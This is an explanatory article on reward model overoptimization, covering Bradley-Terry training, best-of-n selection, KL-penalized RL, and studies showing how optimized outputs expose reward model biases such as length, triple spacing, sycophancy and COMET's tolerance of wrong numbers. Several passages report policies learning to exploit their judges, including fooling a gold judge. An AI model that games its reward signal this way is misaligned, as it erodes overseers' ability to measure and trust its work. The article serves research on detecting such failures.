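# How the outputs of optimization reveal what a reward model overvalues

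## Reward models and what happens when they are optimized

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers use these scores because human judgment is slow and expensive, and training a chatbot requires far more judgments than people could supply. The reward model learns from a limited sample of human choices, so it misjudges some responses, and some of its errors are systematic. For example, it may score responses too highly because they are long or sound confident. When developers select or train for high scores, whatever the reward model overvalues becomes more common in the responses. Researchers can therefore use the responses as evidence about the reward model's errors.

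### Learning a score from pairs

Reward models are usually trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked hired labelers which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better, and collected about 65,000 such comparisons. They then took a language model that could already write summaries, added an output layer that returns a single number, and trained the model until it tended to give the chosen summary a higher number than the rejected one.

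The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training minimizes the loss

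$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

with $y_w$ the response the labeler chose and $y_l$ the one the labeler rejected. The loss is small when the chosen response has a comfortable lead and grows quickly when the rejected one is far ahead.

This formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the loss, so a score of 3 means nothing without the score of another response to the same prompt. The labels also don't include the reasons for each preference. Suppose longer summaries win more often because they tend to cover more of the post. A reward model can then lower its loss by tracking coverage, length, or a mixture of the two, and the preference pairs may not determine which one it learns. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an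 identification problem, in which many reward functions explain the same preference data, and in some of them an irrelevant feature looks just like a relevant one.

An ordinary language model with grading instructions can also serve as a reward model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had such LLM judges score each response with a whole number from 0 to 9. For the reward, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. In a second version, the judge compared responses in pairs, and each response's reward was the share of its rivals that it beat.

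### Two ways of using the score

The language model that writes the responses is the policy. Before anyone optimizes it against the reward model, it is the reference policy.

In best-of-n selection, a developer samples $n$ responses to a prompt from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward model score. This does not change any weights, so a strange response can be selected only if it is among the $n$ samples.

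Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Over many rounds this can make common what the reference policy would almost never have written. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy moves from where it started. The full objective is

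$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over responses from the trained policy $\pi$, of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

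This objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which real training only approximates. If $\beta = 0.5$ and two responses start out equally likely, one that scores a point higher ends up $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. A two-point lead makes it about 55 times as likely. The policy therefore depends on the size of scoring errors as well as on how responses are ranked, so two reward models that rank every pair alike can still produce different policies.

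KL divergence is also a rough measure of how much optimization has taken place. For best-of-n, the standard formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which later work proved is an upper bound. It gives about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$, so taking 60 times as many samples less than doubles the value.

### The score rises and the quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizing policies against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties ranging from strong to weak, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

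Measuring that effect carefully takes an enormous number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They used those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized policies against the proxies using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They could compute the gold score at every stage without any human labeling.

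The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, peaked, and fell. They named this overoptimization and connected it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

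The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and from one reward model to another. Roughly, $a$ measures the early gain and $b$ measures the effect that eventually reverses it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$, so the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the new results well when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$.

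Overoptimization lowered the gold score less when the proxy was larger. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy did not overoptimize more, and the gold scores for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, much as ending the training early would have, but it did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this last result could depend heavily on their training settings.

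The basic picture has held up with newer models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL budget. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimization brings no more gain and risks doing harm. Adding comparisons raises the maximum gain slowly because of the logarithm. If the law holds exactly, doubling the maximum gain requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power.

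LLM judges show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its labels. Policies trained against judges that did not reason before scoring mostly received the top score of 9 from those judges, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this. When the training judge did reason before scoring, the gold score rose as well, but the researchers read the responses and found that the policies had learned to fool the gold judge too. A rising gold score is therefore reliable evidence of improvement only if the gold judge is reliable, whether that judge is a group of humans, a stronger model or a simulated true reward. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their own design, which cannot detect differences between the gold labels and what people really want.

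A fall isn't inevitable either. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simple counterexample, a reward model that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. It still ranks responses perfectly, so selecting on it does no damage. Whether errors do damage depends on whether they favor responses that optimization can reach.

### Which features caused the fall

A developer can use Gao's curve to judge roughly when to stop optimizing. Fixing the reward model requires knowing which properties of the responses it overvalued, and Gao and colleagues did not catalogue those. They attributed the curve's fall mostly to responses drifting outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, answer length might correlate with quality within that range but not outside it. This example was hypothetical for their experiment, although they mentioned having seen overlong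 answers in others.

Their appendix shows how hard it is to tell by eye what a reward model overvalues. It follows best-of-n on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At $n = 10$, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At $n = 100$, it was a sentence about tornadoes and sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The proxy may have rewarded the full sentence, the encyclopedic tone or the vocabulary, and one riddle is not enough to determine which. At $n = 30{,}000$, the selected answer was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored higher than "A sponge".

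A shortcut is a feature that raises the reward model's score more than it raises the quality people would recognize. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found one in Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard leaderboard at the time. They took an answer to a question about whether a military takeover after an election can ever stabilize a country, and made a copy with three spaces between the words instead of one. The reward model scored the copy higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5, their trusted judge, preferred the normal spacing, as people presumably would.

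Those two copies form a counterfactual pair, two versions of a response that differ only in the feature under test. A single pair could be a fluke, so Wang and colleagues averaged over many. The bias strength of a feature $A$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\big],$$

the average difference in reward between the version with the feature and the version without it. For triple spacing, on a batch of prompts about political events and figures, it came to 0.41. Under Bradley–Terry, a lead of that size amounts to predicting that people would choose the gappy version about 60% of the time. The trusted judge's win rate for it was 3%.

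Some features, such as correct dates, should raise the reward, so a positive bias strength alone does not show a defect. Wang and colleagues therefore count a feature as a bias only if its bias strength is positive and the judge prefers the version without it more than half the time.

An exploited output is a whole response that scores highly with the reward model and poorly with the trusted judge. In the simulated experiments in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use a strict definition that requires the reward model to score the response above the reference policy's average and the gold score to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below that average. A sound answer with triple spaces might contain a shortcut without coming close to meeting this definition. An exploited output may contain several shortcuts, along with faults unrelated to its high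 score.

### From outputs to a diagnosis

Getting from a pile of high-scoring responses to a named shortcut takes four steps. Length is the easiest feature to follow through them.

1. **Optimize.** Push responses toward high scores, with best-of-n, reinforcement learning or a deliberate search for responses that a second judge would mark down. For *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained policies with PPO against several reward models, one of them built from human choices between long answers to general questions (the WebGPT dataset).
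2. **Compare the outputs with a baseline.** The natural baseline is the reference policy on the same prompts. On WebGPT the average answer went from 100 tokens to 230. Without the first number, the second would say little about the reward model.
3. **Name the features that changed.** Here the change was length, and Singhal and colleagues checked how much of the higher reward went with it. They sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the WebGPT gain remained. The rest came from moving into longer bands. On a set of technical questions, by contrast, about half of the gain survived.
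4. **Test each feature with a controlled edit.** Longer answers might also be more informative, and sorting by length can't separate the two. An experimenter has to change the one feature, leave the rest alone and score the response again.

Stiennon and colleagues ran a rough version of the fourth step in 2020. They asked labelers to improve summaries with minimal edits. When the edits also made the summary shorter, a separate group of people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Missing content is unlikely to explain the gap, because the edits were supposed to be improvements. However, it is hard to edit only one feature of a text, because changing one tends to change others.

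Researchers don't always train a policy to find what a reward model overvalues. Wang and colleagues had a language model look for trends among ordinary sampled responses and their scores, propose features, and refine the promising ones over several rounds of edits. A typo in one of the samples led them to triple spacing. This method takes less compute than reinforcement learning, but it starts from what unoptimized models already write, and a reward model can judge such responses accurately and still fail when a policy is optimized against it. The largest non-reasoning judge that Liu and colleagues trained scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of test responses, yet every policy they trained against it ended up exploiting it.

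## Why optimized outputs carry information about the reward model

For best-of-n selection and KL-penalized training, exact formulas relate a response's score to its probability after optimization, so a researcher can use them to learn about scores from probabilities. If a feature has become more common, the responses containing it must have tended to score well, but this alone doesn't show that the reward model overvalues the feature. A reward model can also badly overvalue a feature that hardly becomes more common.

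### What selection does to a feature

Take one prompt, and suppose that no two responses get the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random response from the reference policy scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The selected response scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ samples do, which has probability $F(y)^n$. Subtracting the cases in which all of them score lower gives the distribution of the selected response, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024):

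$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

The difference $F(y) - F^-(y)$ is the response's original probability, and by algebra $\pi^{(n)}(y)$ is at most $n$ times that probability. For example, best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely, however high its score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this limit in its error bounds.

The same limit applies to features. Suppose every response with a certain feature outscores every response without it, and the feature occurs in a fraction $p$ of samples. The selected response then has the feature unless all $n$ samples lack it, so the feature's frequency among selected responses is $1-(1-p)^n$. A feature that occurs in 20% of samples appears in 97% of best-of-16 selections, while one that occurs in 0.01% of samples appears in 0.16% of them. The reward model always prefers responses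 with the feature in both cases, but a researcher reading a thousand selected responses would expect to see the rare feature only once or twice. It would take about 6,900 samples per prompt for the rare feature to appear in half of the selected responses.

Most features don't always win. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for the general case. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Then

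$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(n)}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; F^{\,n-1}\big).$$

With $n = 16$, the weight $F^{15}$ is 0.46 for a response at the 95th percentile of scores and 0.00003 for one at the median. Best-of-16 outputs therefore show the features of top-scoring responses but almost nothing about how the reward model ranks mediocre ones.

### How far selection moves the policy

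The formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for the KL divergence of best-of-n follows from the same distribution. If every single response is very improbable, $F$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a response at quantile $u$ becomes $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the selected responses gives

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

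*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives conditions under which the formula is exact: no two responses have the same score, there are infinitely many responses, and the distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing. A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so for real models the formula is only an upper bound, though usually a close one. Beirami and colleagues proved that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely response. If $\delta$ is one in a billion and $n$ is 1,000, the error is below 0.002.

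The formula can overestimate the divergence when answers are short. If a model has only two possible answers and they are equally likely, the true divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84 at $n = 16$ and keeps growing. Beirami and colleagues found an overestimate at around 20 samples for the prompt "What is the capital of France?"

Exposing a rarer feature also requires a larger KL divergence. Making every response contain a feature that started at frequency $p$ requires a divergence of at least $\log(1/p)$, which is 9.2 nats for a feature found in 0.01% of samples. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats in tasks such as summarization before true performance began to fall. Best-of-$n$ needs $n = 60{,}000$ to reach the same divergence, so training can expose shortcuts that best-of-$n$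 would not expose with any practical number of samples.

### What KL-penalized training does to a feature

Write $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization. In this notation the optimal policy given earlier is $\pi_\lambda(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}/Z_\lambda$, where $Z_\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Mathematicians call this an exponential tilt of the reference policy. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

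$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log \pi_\lambda(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r].$$

A response gains probability while its score is above the policy's current average and loses probability while its score is below. Multiplying by $g(y)$ and averaging over responses gives the rate at which the feature's frequency changes:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}\big[g\,(r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(g, r).$$

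A feature spreads at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. Shapira and colleagues proved this for any bounded feature, including ones measured on a scale, such as length up to some maximum. For a feature that is either present or absent, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward between responses with the feature and responses without it, where $p$ is the share of responses that have the feature. A one-point gap gives a starting rate of 0.16 for a feature found in 20% of responses and 0.0001 for one found in 0.01%.

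Rare features start slowly here too, but a large enough bonus makes up for it. Suppose a feature found in 0.01% of responses adds four points and has no other connection to the score. At $\beta = 0.5$, its odds grow by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000, and it ends up in 23% of responses. Best-of-n doesn't scale with the size of the bonus in this way. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) points out that the best-of-n distribution is not the optimum of the KL-penalized objective and depends only on how the reward model ranks responses. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n does approximate an exponential tilt, in which $\beta$ shrinks roughly as the spread of the scores divided by $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the optimization pressure grows very slowly with the number of samples.

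The covariance in the formula is computed under the current policy, so its sign can change during training. Shapira and colleagues describe a type of case in which this happens. As an illustration, suppose half of all responses have a feature, and each of those scores 1. Responses without it score 0, except for 1% of them that score 5. Responses with the feature have a much higher average reward, so light optimization favors it, and at $\beta = 2$ it appears in 60% of responses. Stronger optimization lowers that share to 52% at $\beta = 1$ and 3% at $\beta = 0.5$, where the initially rare responses that score 5 make up most of the output. A researcher who looked only at the final policy would wrongly conclude that the reward model penalizes the feature.

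Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the gap in average reward between responses that agree with a user's mistaken belief and responses that correct it predicts whether optimization makes agreement more or less common. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses of each kind and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When they then ran best-of-n with an ordinary policy, agreement became more common as $n$ grew on those prompts and rarer on the others. The gap may partly reflect tone, since they used different instructions to produce the two kinds of response and did not control for length or sentiment.

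### Features that rise without being rewarded

A feature can covary positively with the reward without affecting it. Suppose a reward model adds one point to long answers and nothing else affects its score. Long answers make up 30% of the reference policy's responses. Lists appear in 60% of long answers and 20% of short ones, so they appear in 32% of all responses before optimization.

At $\beta = 0.5$, each long answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.39$. The new share of long answers is

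$$\frac{0.3 \times 7.39}{0.3 \times 7.39 + 0.7} \approx 0.76.$$

The share of responses with lists is unchanged within each length, so lists now appear in $0.76 \times 0.6 + 0.24 \times 0.2 \approx 0.50$ of all responses, up from 0.32. The reward model's scores don't depend on lists, but someone who counted only lists would report a bias toward them.

A different reward model, which ignored length and gave lists about 0.39 points, would produce the same rise in lists. But long answers would rise only to 37%, and the share of them containing lists would go from 60% to 76%, whereas under the first reward model that share stays at 60%. Comparing answers of similar length, as Singhal and colleagues did with rewards, would tell the two apart, but only if the researcher thinks to measure length. If the reward model rewarded a feature nobody had measured, such as a confident tone, lists would again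 look like the cause.

A feature may also spread because it makes responses better. Write the score as $r = q + e$, where $q$ is the quality people would recognize and $e$ is the reward model's error. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g, r) = \mathrm{Cov}(g, q) + \mathrm{Cov}(g, e).$$

A policy that starts citing correct dates may be responding to the first term. Only the second term reflects the reward model's mistakes, but the optimized outputs reflect the sum of both. Separating the two requires a trusted judge, and even a positive second term could come from a feature like lists in the example above. Drift can identify candidate features, but showing that one of them is a shortcut requires a controlled edit.

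A single exploited output is weaker evidence still. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction, in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. This "winner's curse" would occur even if the reward model's errors were pure noise, unrelated to any feature, because selection would still favor responses the model happened to overrate. Some exploited outputs may therefore contain no identifiable shortcut. A feature that recurs across many prompts is much harder to explain as noise.

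### Shortcuts that produce little drift

A feature's covariance with the reward can't be larger than the product of their standard deviations, so if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, no feature will spread quickly, including the ones the model overvalues. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward's variance to the power $-1/3$. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer.

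How far apart a reward model scores responses is a different property from its accuracy, which depends only on how it ranks pairs. Razin and colleagues showed that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. The spread of scores also depends on the policy, since one reward model can separate the typical responses of one language model and barely separate those of another. A training run with little drift may have been too short. Before comparing the drift caused by two reward models, a researcher also has to put their scores on the same scale because, as Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying every reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$.

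An experiment that added bonuses for chosen features to the reward suggests that rarity also matters in practice. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, against an LLM judge and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature. They tested four features (particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific format), each on an instruction-following dataset and a medical one. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following data and the format in the medical data. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to find them within the training run, but did not test this.

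In the other six runs, exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The researchers compared the starting point with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which measures whether successful responses had the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. On the instruction-following data, odds ratios of 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53 went with starts at steps 116, 301 and 478. On the medical data, 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57 went with steps 68, 91 and 460. Six runs are few, but the covariance formula predicts this pattern. With a reward of $s + 0.5g$, where $s$ is the judge's ordinary score, the covariance is

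$$\mathrm{Cov}(g, s) + 0.5\,p(1-p).$$

The second term is tiny for a rare feature. The first term makes the feature spread faster if it tends to occur in good responses and slower if it tends to occur in bad ones. A shortcut that accompanies good work therefore appears early, and it is the hardest kind to recognize because the responses are actually improving at the same time.

Rarity also explains how a reward model can pass a standard test and still fail under optimization. If it misjudges every comparison involving a feature found in 0.01% of the audit distribution (the fixed set of responses used to test it), its accuracy falls by at most 0.02 percentage points. But in the earlier example with the four-point bonus, the same feature reached 23% of the policy-induced distribution (the responses the optimized policy writes). Lamparth and colleagues use this gap between the two distributions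 to prove that fixed test sets cannot certify a repair.

### The same error under different methods

Wahi built a model small enough to show exactly how the optimization method affects which errors the outputs reveal. It has five possible outputs and two faulty reward models, or proxies.

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
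| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Proxy B greatly overrates the most common one, a, which is worthless. The average true reward before optimization is 0.3085.

Wahi compared three methods: best-of-n with up to 4,096 samples, the exponential tilt with $1/\beta$ up to 20, and a rough stand-in for rewriting a prompt. The stand-in shifts all five probabilities together along one fixed direction, toward e or toward a, by a limited amount.

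Under proxy A, best-of-n raised the true reward to about 0.680 at $n = 8$, where it mostly picked c. With more samples, it shifted to the overrated outputs. At $n = 100$ it picked d 59% of the time and e 39% of the time, and the true reward was slightly below its starting value. With thousands of samples it picked e almost every time, and the true reward fell to 0.100. Under the tilt, the true reward peaked at 0.666 and fell to 0.398, with probability still spread over c, d and e. The prompt method finished with a true reward of 0.603 because its limited range kept it from concentrating on e.

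That limit gave no protection under proxy B. The error was already in half of the reference policy's outputs, and the prompt method ended with a true reward of 0.042 and a proxy score of 0.870. Best-of-n and the tilt also got worse from the start. Drawing two samples and keeping the one with the higher proxy score cut the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18.

With the true reward in place of the feature, the covariance formula predicts these initial changes under the tilt. Under the reference policy, the true reward's covariance is about 0.10 with proxy A and about −0.03 with proxy B. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns for selection methods: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall (as under A), an immediate decline (as under B), and a decline followed by a recovery.

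Someone diagnosing proxy A from these outputs would get different answers depending on the method. Heavy selection points to e, and moderate selection points mostly to d. With the prompt method, c is still the most common output, at 47%, and e makes up 11%. Each answer accurately describes the outputs it came from but gives an incomplete picture of the proxy.

How far a policy has moved does not determine how much it exploits an error. Wahi shows this with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, one of which a proxy wrongly scores as 1. A policy that raises the probability of one of the other two to 70% has a KL divergence of 0.280 and produces the overrated output less often. A policy that raises the overrated output from 33% to 40% has a KL divergence of only 0.013 but a larger average error.

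These calculations assume that optimization reaches the exact tilt, no matter how hard good outputs are to find. A real training run has to sample an output before it can reinforce it. Output e would turn up about once in 200 responses, but a shortcut that occurs once in ten million might never turn up, however highly the reward model would score it.

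## Evidence from best-of-n selection

The simplest way to look for what a reward model overvalues is to run best-of-n selection and see what the selected outputs have in common. In an early and unusually thorough example from machine translation, this method exposed a weakness that an earlier test had missed.

### Wrong numbers in selected translations

COMET is a model that scores translations. Its developers trained it to predict human ratings, so it works much like a reward model, except that it also takes a reference translation as input. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) looked for COMET's weaknesses by using it to select among machine translations.

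In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a translation model first writes a set $C$ of sample translations of a sentence $x$, in this case 100 of them. There is no human reference to compare them with, so the samples serve as references for one another. COMET scores each candidate against every sample, and the candidate with the highest average score wins:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in C}\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y' \in C} u(x, y, y').$$

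Here $u(x,y,y')$ is COMET's score for candidate $y$ when $y'$ stands in for the reference. The procedure is best-of-100 selection, with the average as the reward.

Amrhein and Sennrich used COMET to choose among 100 sampled translations of each of about 1,000 news sentences in each direction between German and English. They compared its choices with those of chrF++, an older metric that counts overlapping strings of characters and words. One German sentence said that someone called Green left a band in 1970, but the translation COMET chose gave the year as 1980. In another, President Tebboune of Algeria became "Tebboene". In several such cases, COMET chose a translation with an error even though most of the 100 samples had the right number or name.

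To see how common this was, the researchers wrote a program that flagged numbers appearing in only the source or only the translation. They checked the flagged numbers by hand because some were legitimate, such as "15:00" for "3 pm". Genuine errors affected 4.4% of numbers when translations were selected with the older metric BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with the 2021 version. All the translations were selected from samples from the same translation models, so the gap comes from the metrics.

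The evidence on names was less consistent. In translations into German, names matched the human reference less well when the translations were selected with the 2020 version (54 out of 100) than with BLEU (63). In translations into English, the score was 65 with both.

COMET's developers trained it to compare a translation with a human reference, but MBR uses it to compare one flawed sample with another. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore repeated the selection with two human translations as the references. The 2021 version's scores on numbers rose from 82 to 91 out of 100 for translation into English and from 77 to 86 into German, so much of its 16.6% error rate probably came from using samples as references. The 2020 version's scores barely changed, so that doesn't explain its errors.

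### How a wrong number could win

The researchers then tested the 2020 version by changing one digit, number, letter of a name or whole name in a correct human translation and measuring how far the translation's average score against the 100 samples fell. For comparison, they made the same kinds of edit to randomly chosen nouns. The score fell by an average of 0.037 for edits to numbers, 0.068 for names and 0.232 for nouns.

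That gap remained when the researchers replaced whole nouns and numbers. In English translations, replacing a noun with another noun lowered the score by 0.320, while replacing a number with another number lowered it by only 0.064. Spelling could still explain part of the original gap, since changing a letter in a noun usually produces a non-word, while changing a digit in a number produces another number. The gap also remained when the researchers edited machine translations and used human translations as the references.

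The 2021 round of an annual competition for translation metrics had already tested for this error. The organizers checked whether each metric scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers, and COMET mostly did. The test did not measure how much a wrong number lowered the score, which matters when candidates differ in many ways at once. Changing one digit lowered COMET's score by 0.024 points in English translations and 0.011 in German ones, while the scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average. A candidate with the wrong year could therefore outscore a correct one through slightly better wording elsewhere.

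Every kind of edit to a number lowered the score on average, so COMET did penalize wrong numbers, but too lightly. Selection can reveal this kind of fault only if the candidates already contain the errors. Beam search, a standard method that looks for the most probable translation, got more numbers right than any of the selection methods. Testing COMET only on beam search output would have revealed much less of the problem.

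Amrhein and Sennrich then tried to fix this by adding about 61,000 translations with deliberately corrupted numbers and names to COMET's roughly 640,000 training examples. They lowered the human rating attached to each corrupted translation, trying three sizes of penalty, and the largest worked best. The table gives the average change in score for each kind of edit.

| Edited item | Original COMET, samples as references | Original COMET, human references | Retrained COMET, samples as references |
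|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | −0.037 | −0.068 | −0.393 |
| Names | −0.068 | −0.123 | −0.343 |
| Random nouns | −0.232 | −0.360 | −0.337 |

The repair looks complete by this measure, but the selected translations improved less. In German, the score for matching numbers rose from 89.1 to 90.2, still below 91.4 for BLEU and 93.4 for chrF++. Substituting a single digit also still lowered COMET's score less than substituting a letter in a noun, a weakness the averages in the table don't show. Using a larger share of corrupted examples didn't help. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the pretrained language model inside COMET represents different numbers in very similar ways, which would be hard to undo with a little extra training.

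Retraining hardly affected COMET's agreement with human ratings. The average correlation across 18 language pairs changed by at most 0.006, so a developer could not have told the repaired version from the original using that benchmark alone.

### Planting a preference for lists and bold text

Unlike Amrhein and Sennrich, who didn't know in advance what they would find, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave reward models a known bias in *From Lists to Emojis*. This makes it possible to check whether selection reveals that bias.

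In one experiment, researchers started with preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and deleted every example that contained bold text or lists, the formatting they wanted to study. A reward model trained on the rest served as the baseline. To plant a bias, they collected responses with this formatting, made copies without it, and labeled the formatted versions as preferred. They then mixed a small number of these pairs into the training data.

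A small share of planted training pairs was enough to make the reward model favor bold text and lists much more often. On 200 test pairs that differed only in formatting, the baseline reward model scored the bold version higher 57.5% of the time. Adding planted pairs that favored bold text, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised that to 88%. The same proportion of pairs favoring lists raised the win rate for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

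Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model with both biases to select among responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. As $n$ grew, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Selection picked up the planted biases, but the increases were modest for a reward model that scored the formatted version higher in at least 80% of the test pairs. One likely reason is that a chat model tends to format all its answers to a given prompt the same way. If all $n$ candidates contain a list, or none do, selection can't affect whether the chosen response has one.

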